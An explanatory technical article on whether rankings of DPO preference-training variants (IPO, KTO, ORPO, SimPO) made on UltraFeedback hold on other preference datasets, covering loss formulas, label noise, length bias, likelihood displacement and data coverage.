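# Do rankings of DPO variants hold on preference datasets other than UltraFeedback?

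## What is being ranked, and what it means for a ranking to hold

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example holds a prompt and two answers, one better and one worse, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented the method as a simpler way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard technique. Other researchers soon altered the DPO formula. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the resulting literature into four broad categories, but the same few variants (IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO) appear repeatedly in comparisons.

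Those comparisons usually end in a table that ranks the methods. Most of the tables come from a single preference dataset, UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4 rather than people. A developer who picks a method from such a table may well train on different data, start from a different model and care about different tests. It therefore matters in practice whether the ranking carries over, and the answer depends a good deal on what "carries over" means.

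### From a starting model to a score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and so to every complete answer. Developers first pretrain the model on a large body of text and then usually fine-tune it on good example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training normally starts from the resulting model.

A preference pair is a prompt with a chosen answer and a rejected one. The labels are relative. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the chosen answer is often just better than the rejected one rather than correct, and that both may be wrong. Pairs are on-policy if the model being trained wrote the answers, and off-policy if other models or people did. In practice, developers also call data on-policy when it comes from a closely related model.

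Training then adjusts the model's weights to lower a loss, a number that depends on the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. DPO and its variants use different formulas for this loss. After training, the researcher scores the model's answers to a set of test prompts. These scores depend on the loss and its settings, the training pairs, the starting model and the tests, so a published ranking of losses is a ranking of combinations of all these. Within one table, only the loss should vary.

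Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method, first trains a separate reward model on the pairs. It then uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the reward model gives to answers the language model generates during training. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) count four models in memory during PPO training, where DPO needs two.

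### The five losses

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen ("winning") answer and $y_l$ for the rejected ("losing") one. The trained model gives an answer the probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$. The reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. The logarithm of their ratio, $\ell(y) = \log(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$, measures how far training has moved that answer up or down. The margin is the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's:

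$$m = \ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)$$

It is zero at the start and grows as training favours the chosen answer. The DPO loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta m)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a setting that controls how closely the model stays to its reference.

Rafailov and colleagues derive the formula from the RLHF goal, which is to maximize a reward $r(x,y)$ minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from the reference model. The exact solution multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, the probability that a person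 prefers one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. The prompt term cancels in the difference, leaving $\sigma(\beta m)$. DPO maximizes the probability of the recorded labels under this model, so it needs no separate reward model. Each step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that shrinks as the margin grows.

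IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) uses the same margin but gives it a target:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the target margin is 5. A pair at margin 10 then has the same IPO loss as a pair at margin 0, and the next training step reduces the margin. Under DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, moving from 0 to 10 cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.31, and any further widening cuts it again. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) designed IPO to stop this unlimited widening in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. However, the target is relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than $1/(2\tau)$, a model with zero IPO loss still gives that answer the higher probability. For example,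 with a target of 5 and a reference model that favours the rejected answer by 8, a perfectly trained model still favours it by 3.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) drops the comparison inside the pair. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, score each answer alone, through its log-ratio $\ell(y)$:

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,[1-\sigma(\beta(\ell(y) - z_0))] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - \ell(y)))] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

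The baseline $z_0$ estimates how far the trained model has drifted from the reference model on answers in general. The loss falls when good answers rise above the baseline or bad ones fall below it. If training raises all answers alike, the baseline rises too and the loss does not improve. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, both 1 by default, let a developer count good and bad examples differently. The method is named after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, who found that people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

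KTO needs only a good or bad label for each answer, so it can train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. To train it on pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues split $n$ pairs into $2n$ single examples, assuming that every chosen answer is desirable and every rejected one undesirable. They rightly call this assumption naive, since an answer chosen only because it was the less bad of two is then labeled desirable.

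ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) does without the reference model and merges SFT with preference training, so that one stage replaces two. *ORPO* (2024) describes the method as a fresh look at what the SFT phase contributes. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, write its loss as

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right), \quad p(y) = \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\right)$$

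Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, so $p$ is a kind of average probability per token. The first term is ordinary SFT on the chosen answer. The second term compares the odds of the two answers and falls as the chosen answer's odds rise relative to the rejected answer's. An answer with $p = 0.8$ has odds of 4 to 1, and one with $p = 0.5$ has even odds. The setting $\lambda$ controls the weight of the second term relative to the first.

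SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) keeps DPO's logistic shape and changes what goes into it. With $a(y)$ for an answer's log-probability divided by its number of tokens, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w) - a(y_l)] - \gamma\big)$$

SimPO drops the reference model and averages each answer's log-probability over its tokens, which is called length normalization. If a 100-token answer averages −1 per token and a 300-token answer averages −0.5, the short answer is likelier by sum (−100 against −150), but the long one is likelier by average. Meng and colleagues prefer the average because it is close to the quantity that guides the model when it writes, whereas the reference model plays no part in writing. The constant $\gamma$ sets the margin by which the chosen answer should lead the rejected one. Averages are much smaller in magnitude than sums, so a $\beta$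 value chosen for another loss does not transfer to SimPO. Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, while the usual default for KTO is 0.1.

| Loss | Reference model | Pairs | Length normalization | Own settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | yes | no | β |
| IPO | yes | yes | no | τ |
| KTO | yes | no, single labels suffice | no | β, λ_D, λ_U |
| ORPO | no | yes | yes | λ |
| SimPO | no | yes | yes | β, γ |

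DPO and IPO are the most similar methods in the table. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) treats them as one objective with two different functions of the same margin. ORPO and SimPO differ more, because changing the reference model cannot affect them and changing the length of the answers affects them differently.

### UltraFeedback and the other datasets

UltraFeedback contains about 64,000 prompts from existing instruction collections. For each prompt, four language models from a larger pool each wrote an answer, and GPT-4 scored every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave it an overall score. *UltraFeedback* (2023) used the data to train reward models, not to compare DPO variants. The reward model trained only on this data beat the open reward models of the time by more than 6 percent in average accuracy.

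The usual way to turn the scores into pairs, as Lambert describes it, is to take the highest-rated answer as chosen and a random lower-rated answer as rejected. The common version has about 61,000 pairs. Because the rejected answers are picked at random, some are nearly as good as the chosen ones and others are far worse. Every answer comes from the original pool of models, so the pairs are off-policy for almost any model trained on them today.

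Some researchers use only the prompts from UltraFeedback and generate new answers. In two of their four main settings, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model, scored them with PairRM, a small ranking model, and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Two results tables can therefore both name UltraFeedback as their source even though the training data behind them share no answers or labels.

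The other datasets that matter here differ from it in the kind of prompt, in who wrote the answers and in who judged them.

| Dataset | Prompts and answers | Who or what decided which answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | About 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic, each with two model-written replies at the end | Human annotators, for helpfulness and harmlessness |
| TL;DR | Reddit posts with model-written summaries | Human annotators |
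| Nectar | Chat prompts with seven answers each from various models | GPT-4, which ranked the seven |
| StackExchange | Forum questions with answers by people | Forum users, through their votes |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors' own prompts, with answers from two anonymous models | The visitors, who can also declare a tie |
| HelpSteer | Prompts with model-written answers, from NVIDIA | Human annotators, who rated several qualities; later editions add direct preferences |
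| Orca pairs | Instruction prompts with one answer from an OpenAI model and one from a smaller Llama 2 model | No judge: the OpenAI model's answer counts as chosen |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Prompts from many sources, with answers from many models, including Tulu 3 itself | Mostly GPT-4o |

HH-RLHF and TL;DR are older than UltraFeedback, and Rafailov and colleagues used both in their first tests of DPO. The original case for DPO was therefore based largely on human labels, and ranking its variants on GPT-4's labels became common later.

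### The benchmarks

Five benchmarks recur in the comparisons. A judge model evaluates the answers on the first three, and a program can check the answers on the other two.

- AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one by GPT-4 Turbo. It yields a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the judge's taste for long answers.
- Arena-Hard has 500 technical problem-solving prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and an older GPT-4 as the opponent.
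- MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, and GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo rates each answer from 1 to 10 without an opponent.
- IFEval tests instructions whose fulfilment a program can verify, such as a demand that every sentence begin with the letter g.
- GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, with credit for the correct final number.

A win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers a model's answer to the opponent's, so it depends on the judge as well as the model. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from a DPO-trained model with summaries from a PPO-trained one. DPO won 47% of the time when GPT-4 was asked only which summary was better, 54% when the prompt also asked which was more concise, and 58% when human raters decided. Changing the judge's instructions moved DPO from just below PPO to just above it. It is also odd that models from one family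 both label the training data in UltraFeedback and grade the answers in AlpacaEval 2.

### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that a ranking of losses holds on a second dataset can mean three things. The first is that the same method wins, which is most of what matters to someone who will train one model with one loss. The second is that the whole order is the same, which is a much stronger claim because five losses can be ordered in 120 ways. The third is that every variant that beat plain DPO on the first dataset, and no variant that lost to it, beats it on the second. A team that already uses DPO and is deciding whether to switch needs this third claim, and may care little how the variants compare with one another.

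An identical order guarantees the same winner and the same sides. Short of that, the claims come apart, and a summary number can hide it. The usual summary is a rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orders through 0 for unrelated ones to −1 for a complete reversal. Spearman's version takes the difference $d$ between each method's two ranks, squares the differences and adds them up. For $n$ methods,

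$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here is a made-up example with four methods and four datasets. The published ranking comes from Dataset A, and the other three are used to test whether it holds.

| Dataset | Order, best first | Rank correlation with A | Same winner as A | Same sides of DPO as A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | SimPO, KTO, DPO, IPO | 1.0 | | |
| B | KTO, SimPO, DPO, IPO | 0.8 | no | yes |
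| C | SimPO, DPO, KTO, IPO | 0.8 | yes | no, KTO falls below DPO |
| D | SimPO, IPO, DPO, KTO | 0.2 | yes | no, KTO and IPO change sides |

On dataset B, SimPO moves from rank 1 to rank 2 and KTO from 2 to 1. The squared differences sum to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Dataset C has the same correlation but the opposite practical meaning. SimPO still ranks first, but a team that switched from DPO to KTO because of dataset A would now be worse off. On dataset D, the headline "SimPO wins again" would still be true, even though the order of the other methods is reversed.

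A high correlation is also more likely to arise by chance when the list is short. Four methods can be ordered in 24 ways, and 4 of those orders correlate with A at 0.8 or more, so a random order has a one in six chance of doing so. Some papers instead use Kendall's version, which is based on the number of pairs of methods that keep their order minus the number that reverse. It gives 0.67 for datasets B and C and exactly 0 for D, so values from the two versions can't be compared directly. Neither version accounts for the size of the gaps between methods. Swapping two neighbouring methods lowers the correlation by the same amount whether their win rates differ by a tenth of a point or by ten points, so a low value can come from a real reversal or from a group of nearly tied methods.

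## Theoretical reasons for the order to depend on the data

A ranking can change between datasets because the methods were nearly tied. It can also change because features of the training pairs, such as how much annotators agree or how much longer the preferred answers are, affect the five losses differently. Many of these differences follow from the loss formulas.

### How far annotators agree

Suppose many people compare answers A and B, and a share $p$ of them prefers A. Let $m$ be the margin of A over B. DPO's average loss on these labels is

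$$-p\log\sigma(\beta m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

Its slope is $\beta(\sigma(\beta m) - p)$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta m) = p$. IPO's average loss is $p(m-c)^2 + (1-p)(m+c)^2$ with $c = 1/(2\tau)$, and setting its slope to zero gives $m = (2p-1)c$. The best margins are therefore

$$m_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad m_{\text{IPO}} = \frac{2p-1}{2\tau}$$

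With $\beta$ and $\tau$ both at 0.1, they come to the following values in nats, the unit of natural logarithms.

| Share preferring A | Best margin under DPO | Best margin under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

A margin of 13.9 nats multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by about a million, and a margin of 3 nats multiplies them by 20.

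Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derived IPO by generalizing the RLHF objective. They replaced the reward with $\Psi(p)$, where $p$ is the probability that people prefer the model's answer to an alternative and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. They called the weight of the penalty $\tau$. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both correspond to $\Psi(p) = \ln(p/(1-p))$, which is very steep near 1. Raising $p$ from 98% to 99% counts for about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, and certainty has infinite value, so no finite penalty can offset it.

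IPO sets $\Psi(p) = p$, which can't exceed 1. The best model has the same form as in the derivation of DPO, but the reward of an answer is $g$, the share of comparisons it wins against a random alternative. The margin between any two answers should therefore equal the difference in their $g$ values divided by $\tau$. Nobody observes $g$ directly, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the same margins minimize a squared error against the recorded labels. Each pair enters once in each direction, with a target of $1/\tau$ when the winner comes first and 0 when the loser does. Minimizing the sum of the two squared errors is equivalent to minimizing a single squared error around their midpoint, $1/(2\tau)$, which is IPO's target.

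The overfitting problem is worse with little data. If 80% of people prefer A but the dataset holds a single comparison, the observed share is 100% or 0%, and the margin that minimizes DPO's loss on that pair is infinite. RLHF has the same weakness in theory, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice its separate reward model underfits and assigns finite rewards, and that DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. They tested the argument on a toy problem with three possible answers and one comparison per pair. DPO put all its probability on the top answer at every $\tau$ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when $\tau$ was large.

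It is less clear how much this affects language models. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the observed share is 100% for almost all pairs. However, a language model can't fit each pair separately, and conflicting labels on similar pairs act like a lower $p$. Developers also stop training long before any margin goes to infinity. The effect therefore probably depends on how predictable a dataset's labels are. The Orca pairs are an extreme case, since the OpenAI model's answer always counts as chosen and a model can learn to recognize its style. IPO's cap should help most there, and less on human labels with many disagreements.

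*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) gives a different reason for the same prediction. It bounds how far the trained model can be from the ideal one when training leaves the loss slightly above its minimum. The bound is looser when the loss is flatter around the minimum. A squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but the logistic loss used in DPO has curvature $p(1-p)$ at its minimum, where $p$ is the probability that people prefer one response to the other. The curvature falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. When people nearly agree, DPO's loss can therefore be close to its minimum while its margin is still far from the ideal one.

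### Longer chosen answers

DPO, IPO and KTO sum log-probabilities over all the tokens of an answer, while SimPO averages them. If each token of a 400-token chosen answer gains 0.01 nats, the sum rises by 4 nats and the average by 0.01. For a 100-token answer with the same gain per token, the sum rises by 1 nat and the average again by 0.01.

If those two answers form a pair and the long one is chosen, a change that makes every token slightly more likely, regardless of content, widens DPO's margin by 3 nats. The loss falls although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. SimPO's per-token difference stays at zero. If a dataset's chosen answers are usually longer, DPO can therefore reduce its loss partly by favouring length, and the trained model may write longer answers as a result. Length normalization removes this way of reducing the loss, so it should matter most on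 such data. Judges that prefer long answers would produce such data.

If the rejected answer is the long one, the shortcut is to make every token less likely instead. Lowering each token's log-probability by 0.01 nats lowers the chosen answer's by 1 nat and the rejected answer's by 4, which again widens the margin by 3. The DPO loss can then fall even as the chosen answer becomes less likely.

When the two answers are equally long, dividing by length only rescales $\beta$ for that pair. With two 200-token answers, SimPO's $\beta$ of 2.0 per token is the same as 0.01 on the sum. SimPO would still differ from DPO in having a fixed $\gamma$ and no reference model, but there would be little reason to expect an advantage from normalization. The evaluation also matters, because a benchmark that rewards long answers can hide the harm from the shortcut or even score it as a gain. There is little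 formal theory on these effects. Agarwal and colleagues analyze the removal of the reference model and report that it makes summaries slightly but consistently worse, but they found no straightforward way to include length normalization in their analysis.

### Wrong labels and single labels

Wrong labels affect DPO and IPO to very different degrees. Suppose a model has correctly learned from other pairs that A is better than B, and is then trained on a similar pair whose label has been flipped, where the margin on the recorded label is −30. DPO weights its update by $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which is 0.95 at this margin and 0.5 at the start of training, so the flipped pair gets about twice the weight of a pair at the start. IPO's update is proportional to the distance between the margin and its target, which is 35 for the flipped pair and 5 at the start of training, so the update is seven times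 as large.

KTO's update instead shrinks as an answer moves away from the baseline in either direction. Its loss contains $\sigma$ rather than $\log \sigma$, so its slope is proportional to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is largest at the baseline. An answer labeled good that sits 30 nats below the baseline has less than a fifth of the effect it would have at the baseline. This is the best theoretical argument for KTO on noisy data. The drawback is that KTO also learns little from answers that are labeled correctly but hard to learn.

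KTO also treats disagreement differently. If a share $p$ of people call an answer good, the rest call it bad, and the baseline $z_0$ stays fixed, KTO's average loss with default weights is $p - (2p-1)\sigma(\beta(\ell - z_0))$. For any $p$ above one half, this loss keeps falling as the answer becomes more likely. Raising $\ell$ without limit is therefore optimal whether 60% or 100% of people approve of the answer. That is appropriate if the other 40% of the labels are mistakes. If they reflect a real difference in taste, KTO still optimizes for the majority's preference, whereas DPO and IPO produce a smaller margin.

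It is therefore unclear whether noisy labels favor IPO over the other two methods. Its cap keeps the model from fitting a single accidental label without limit, but its squared error makes it the most sensitive of the three to labels that contradict what the model has already learned.

A simpler advantage of KTO is that it can use examples labeled individually as good or bad, even when one label is much more common. With 9,000 good examples and 1,000 bad ones, setting the weight on bad examples, $\lambda_U$, to nine times the weight on good ones, $\lambda_D$, gives both groups the same total weight. This doesn't help on UltraFeedback, where splitting the pairs yields equal numbers of good and bad examples, so a ranking made there doesn't test KTO on the kind of data it was designed for.

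### Should the chosen answer become likelier?

The margin is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability minus the change in the rejected answer's, so different pairs of changes can produce the same margin. For example, the margin is 10 nats if the chosen answer gains 5 and the rejected one loses 5, if they gain 15 and 5 respectively, or if they lose 20 and 30. DPO and IPO assign the same loss in all three cases.

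Which of these changes is desirable depends on how the answers compare with what the model already writes. Raising the probability of the chosen answer teaches the model something if a much stronger model wrote it, but makes the model worse if the starting model already writes better answers than both. In the second case, the comparison may still be useful, but it makes more sense to lower the probability of both answers, and to lower that of the rejected one further.

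The loss in Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) controls how far each answer's probability moves from its reference value, as well as the gap between the two answers. One version of APO raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, for data better than the model's own output. Another lowers both, for data that is worse. KTO's baseline is related, since KTO judges each answer against a common level. ORPO's SFT term always raises the probability of the chosen answer, so ORPO should do well with a weak starting model and good chosen answers, and badly with a strong model and old data. UltraFeedback's answers could be better or worse than the model's own, depending on the model.

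A preference label does not show whether both answers are good, both are poor, or one is much better than the other, as Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*. They therefore use the gap between the two answers' ratings, which UltraFeedback supplies. They subtract a multiple of that gap inside DPO's logistic function, so that a clearly better answer needs a wider margin to reach the same loss. Averaged over three starting models, this version beat DPO, IPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. However, the gap does not show whether the chosen answer is good. Ratings of 9 and 7 have the same gap as ratings of 3 and 1, but a developer would want to imitate the chosen answer only in the first pair.

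DPO tends to lower the probability of the rejected answer more than it raises that of the chosen one. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reference model assigns the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the chosen answer's probability to 1 would add only 0.9 nats to the margin, while lowering the rejected answer's probability can add any amount. The loss is also four times as steep in the rejected answer's probability as in the chosen one's, and that ratio grows as the rejected answer becomes less likely. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) reaches the same conclusion from the geometry of the gradients, without experiments. The example exaggerates the limit on raising the chosen answer's probability, because real answers of hundreds of tokens have tiny probabilities and so have much more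 room to rise.

A common fix is to add an SFT term on the chosen answer, much as ORPO does. Cho and colleagues calculate that with typical settings ($\beta$ of 0.1 and an SFT weight of 1), this term pushes up the chosen answer's probability at least ten times as hard as DPO does. The method is then largely SFT, and its results depend on whether the chosen answers are worth imitating. They prefer to limit the rejected answer's influence by replacing its probability in the loss with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities, so that pushing it towards zero does little to reduce the loss further.

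### Likelihood displacement

Sometimes the chosen answer becomes less likely during training even though the loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The displacement is benign if the lost probability goes to answers that mean much the same as the chosen one, but the probability can also go to answers that mean the opposite.

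They showed the harmful kind using only one prompt and single-token answers. After an SFT phase, they trained the small language model OLMo-1B with DPO to prefer "No" over "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose. This happened because the model represents "No" and "Never" similarly, so the update that separates them mostly cancels what they share, including their negative meaning. The rest of the update can raise the probability of quite different words.

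For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score for each pair:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h_k^{w},\ \sum_j h_j^{l} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h_k^{w} \Big\|^2$$

The vectors $h^w$ and $h^l$ are the model's internal states at each token of the chosen and rejected answers. The first term estimates how much lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the chosen answer's. The second estimates how much training on the chosen answer raises its probability. A high score predicts displacement.

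Razin and colleagues tested the score on UltraFeedback by training models with DPO on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The probability of the chosen answers fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring group. The same loss on the same dataset can therefore raise or lower the probability of the chosen answers, depending on which pairs are used. High-scoring pairs often had longer rejected answers, which fits the backward length shortcut above. They attribute this pattern to the models' internal states, which nearly always point in broadly similar directions, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score.

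Displacement is a weak reason to prefer IPO to DPO, because Razin and colleagues found it with IPO as well. They did not test KTO or ORPO. ORPO's SFT term should offer some protection, since adding such a term to DPO prevented the worst effects in their safety experiment. In that experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers the model had written itself. With DPO alone, its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs, so DPO was mostly separating one refusal from another, and probability moved to compliance. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores raised the refusal rate by more than adding the SFT term did. For general instruction-following, Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign, given how well DPO has worked there.

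### Who wrote the answers

The refusal experiment used on-policy pairs, which are otherwise preferable in theory. The usual argument for them concerns coverage, meaning how well the answers in the dataset represent those the model might give. An appendix by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues gives an example with three possible answers, only two of which are compared in the data. IPO fixes only the ratio between those two. If the target margin is 5 nats and the reference model treats all three answers alike, that ratio should be about 148 to 1. A model that gives the two answers 66% and 0.45% satisfies this, but so does one that gives them 1.48% and 0.01% and puts the remaining 98.5% on the third answer, which annotators never saw. IPO's cap on the margin does not prevent this.

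Off-policy pairs make such gaps more likely. Raheja and Pochhi summarize the formal result that methods that train on a fixed set of pairs, such as DPO and IPO, need data that cover the answers of every model that training might produce, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the best model's answers. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) attributes part of this difference to the reward model's scores, which stay bounded in practice and so keep the final model from shifting to an answer absent from the data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a worst-case limit for any method that learns from fixed pairs, whatever its loss. If a different language model wrote the answers, the limit depends on how well that model's answers cover the target.

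These results are more useful for choosing data than for choosing a loss, because poor coverage hurts all the offline losses. Coverage can change the ranking only through how each loss handles unseen answers. Agarwal and colleagues note that an SFT-like term keeps training from degenerating when the data cover few answers, which favours ORPO on off-policy pairs if the chosen answers are good. The reference model gives DPO and IPO limited help, because they compare the trained model with it only on answers in the dataset, whereas the penalty in RLHF applies to whatever the model currently writes. The two checks nearly coincide on fresh on-policy pairs, so the reference model should help more there. That would favour DPO and IPO over SimPO, although none of these papers derives that ordering.

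### The case that the losses are much the same

All of this might matter very little after tuning. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, as a single family. Each applies a convex function $f$ to $\beta m$: a logistic curve for DPO, a parabola for IPO, and for SLiC a hinge, which falls in a straight line until $\beta m$ reaches 1 and is flat from there. Near the start of training, where margins are small, any smooth member of the family looks like

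$$f(\beta m) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta m + \tfrac{1}{2}f''(0)\,\beta^2 m^2$$

The linear term favors a wider margin, and the squared term limits it. Their sum is a parabola, as is the IPO loss, so every smooth loss in the family initially behaves like IPO with some regularization strength.

The same $\beta$ corresponds to different strengths in different losses. For DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, the parabola has its minimum at a margin of 20 nats. IPO has the same target when $\tau = 0.025$, not 0.1, and with that setting the best margins from the earlier table are much closer together. When 60% prefer A, the best margin is 4.1 for DPO and 4.0 for IPO. At 80%, the margins are 13.9 and 12. They differ widely only near unanimity, reaching 46 and 19.6 at 99%. A good part of the contrast between DPO and IPO was therefore due to their settings, and anyone who compared the two losses at the same nominal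 value would mistake it for a difference between methods. Papers also scale IPO differently. At the same nominal value, the squared loss of Tang and colleagues has twice the target of the original.

They tested the argument on summarization with human labels, treating the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter model as ground truth. They varied the loss, $\beta$, the learning rate and the length of training. For every loss, quality first rose and then fell as the trained model moved away from its starting point, and it peaked at similar levels and distances. The best $\beta$ was about 1 for the squared loss and about 10 for most others. They also compared the losses on 2,000 summaries with Google's PaLM-2 as judge. The losses again performed about equally well, and $\beta$ appeared to matter more than the choice of loss.

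This is good evidence that DPO and IPO can switch order for reasons unrelated to the data, but it is not decisive. Agarwal and colleagues also used a summarization task and found the squared loss better than the logistic one, as their curvature argument predicts. The approximation is also weakest at large margins on nearly unanimous labels, where IPO is supposed to help. And the family is narrower than the list of methods in most rankings, because it contains only losses that depend on the margin. It leaves out KTO's separate treatment of each answer, ORPO's SFT term and SimPO's length normalization. Tuning $\beta$ can't reproduce that normalization when lengths vary, because it can't turn a sum over tokens into an average.

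### Predictions for experiments

An experiment can test most of these arguments by changing one property of the pairs and keeping the starting model and the tests fixed.

| Change in the data | Predicted change in the order | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels become more predictable | IPO gains on DPO | The gap disappears once each loss has its own best setting |
| Chosen answers become longer than rejected ones | SimPO and ORPO gain on DPO in length-controlled win rate | The gap is just as large on pairs of equal length |
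| Someone flips a share of the labels at random | KTO loses less than DPO | All methods lose about equally |
| Chosen answers become worse than the starting model's own | ORPO falls | ORPO keeps its place |
| The two answers in each pair become more alike | DPO and IPO both lose probability on chosen answers, and an SFT term helps | Chosen answers hold steady without the term |

If the family argument is right, DPO and IPO should nearly tie on every dataset after tuning. Chance alone would still change their order from one dataset to the next, so a reversal between them is weak evidence that the data matter. A reversal involving KTO, ORPO or SimPO is more informative, provided that it occurs on data with the property in question and the gap is larger than the noise.

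## What the papers that introduced the variants reported

IPO came first, and KTO, ORPO and SimPO followed within a few months of one another in the first half of 2024. Each paper was meant to show that a new loss could beat DPO, so the evidence comes from people who knew one method well and chose its settings, the methods it was compared with, and the tests. This evidence can show that a method wins under those conditions, but only the KTO and ORPO papers offer evidence on whether it would also win on other preference data, because only they used human labels as well as UltraFeedback.

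| New loss | Preference data | Starting models | Rivals | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Invented comparisons among three answers | No language model | DPO | Learned probabilities |
| KTO | HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant and SHP mixed; OpenAssistant alone; UltraFeedback | Pythia 1.4B to 12B, Llama 7B to 30B, Mistral 7B | DPO, ORPO, SLiC and others | GPT-4 and human judges, benchmark accuracy |
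| ORPO | HH-RLHF; UltraFeedback | OPT 125M to 1.3B, Phi-2, Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B | SFT, PPO, DPO | A reward model, AlpacaEval, MT-Bench |
| SimPO | UltraFeedback with original answers; UltraFeedback prompts with new answers | Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, two versions of each | Eight losses, including DPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench |

### IPO: no preference dataset at all

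Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues supported their theory only with small problems like the three-answer one described earlier. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes the evidence as a synthetic bandit experiment, in which the learner chooses among a few fixed options. The original paper therefore gives no win rate over DPO to check on a second dataset, and every ranking of IPO on language models comes from other researchers' experiments.

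In a later toy problem, changing only the number of comparisons per pair reversed the order of the two losses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) also uses three answers, with a model that has a single adjustable parameter. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO reached an average reward of 1.17 and IPO 1.03. With 50 comparisons of one pair and five of each of the others, IPO did better, at 0.969 against 0.895, and both losses put the answers in the wrong order. In both cases IPO moved the parameter about a quarter as far as DPO did, so it gained less when the data favored the right direction and lost less when they did not. A different $\tau$ might have removed most of the contrast.

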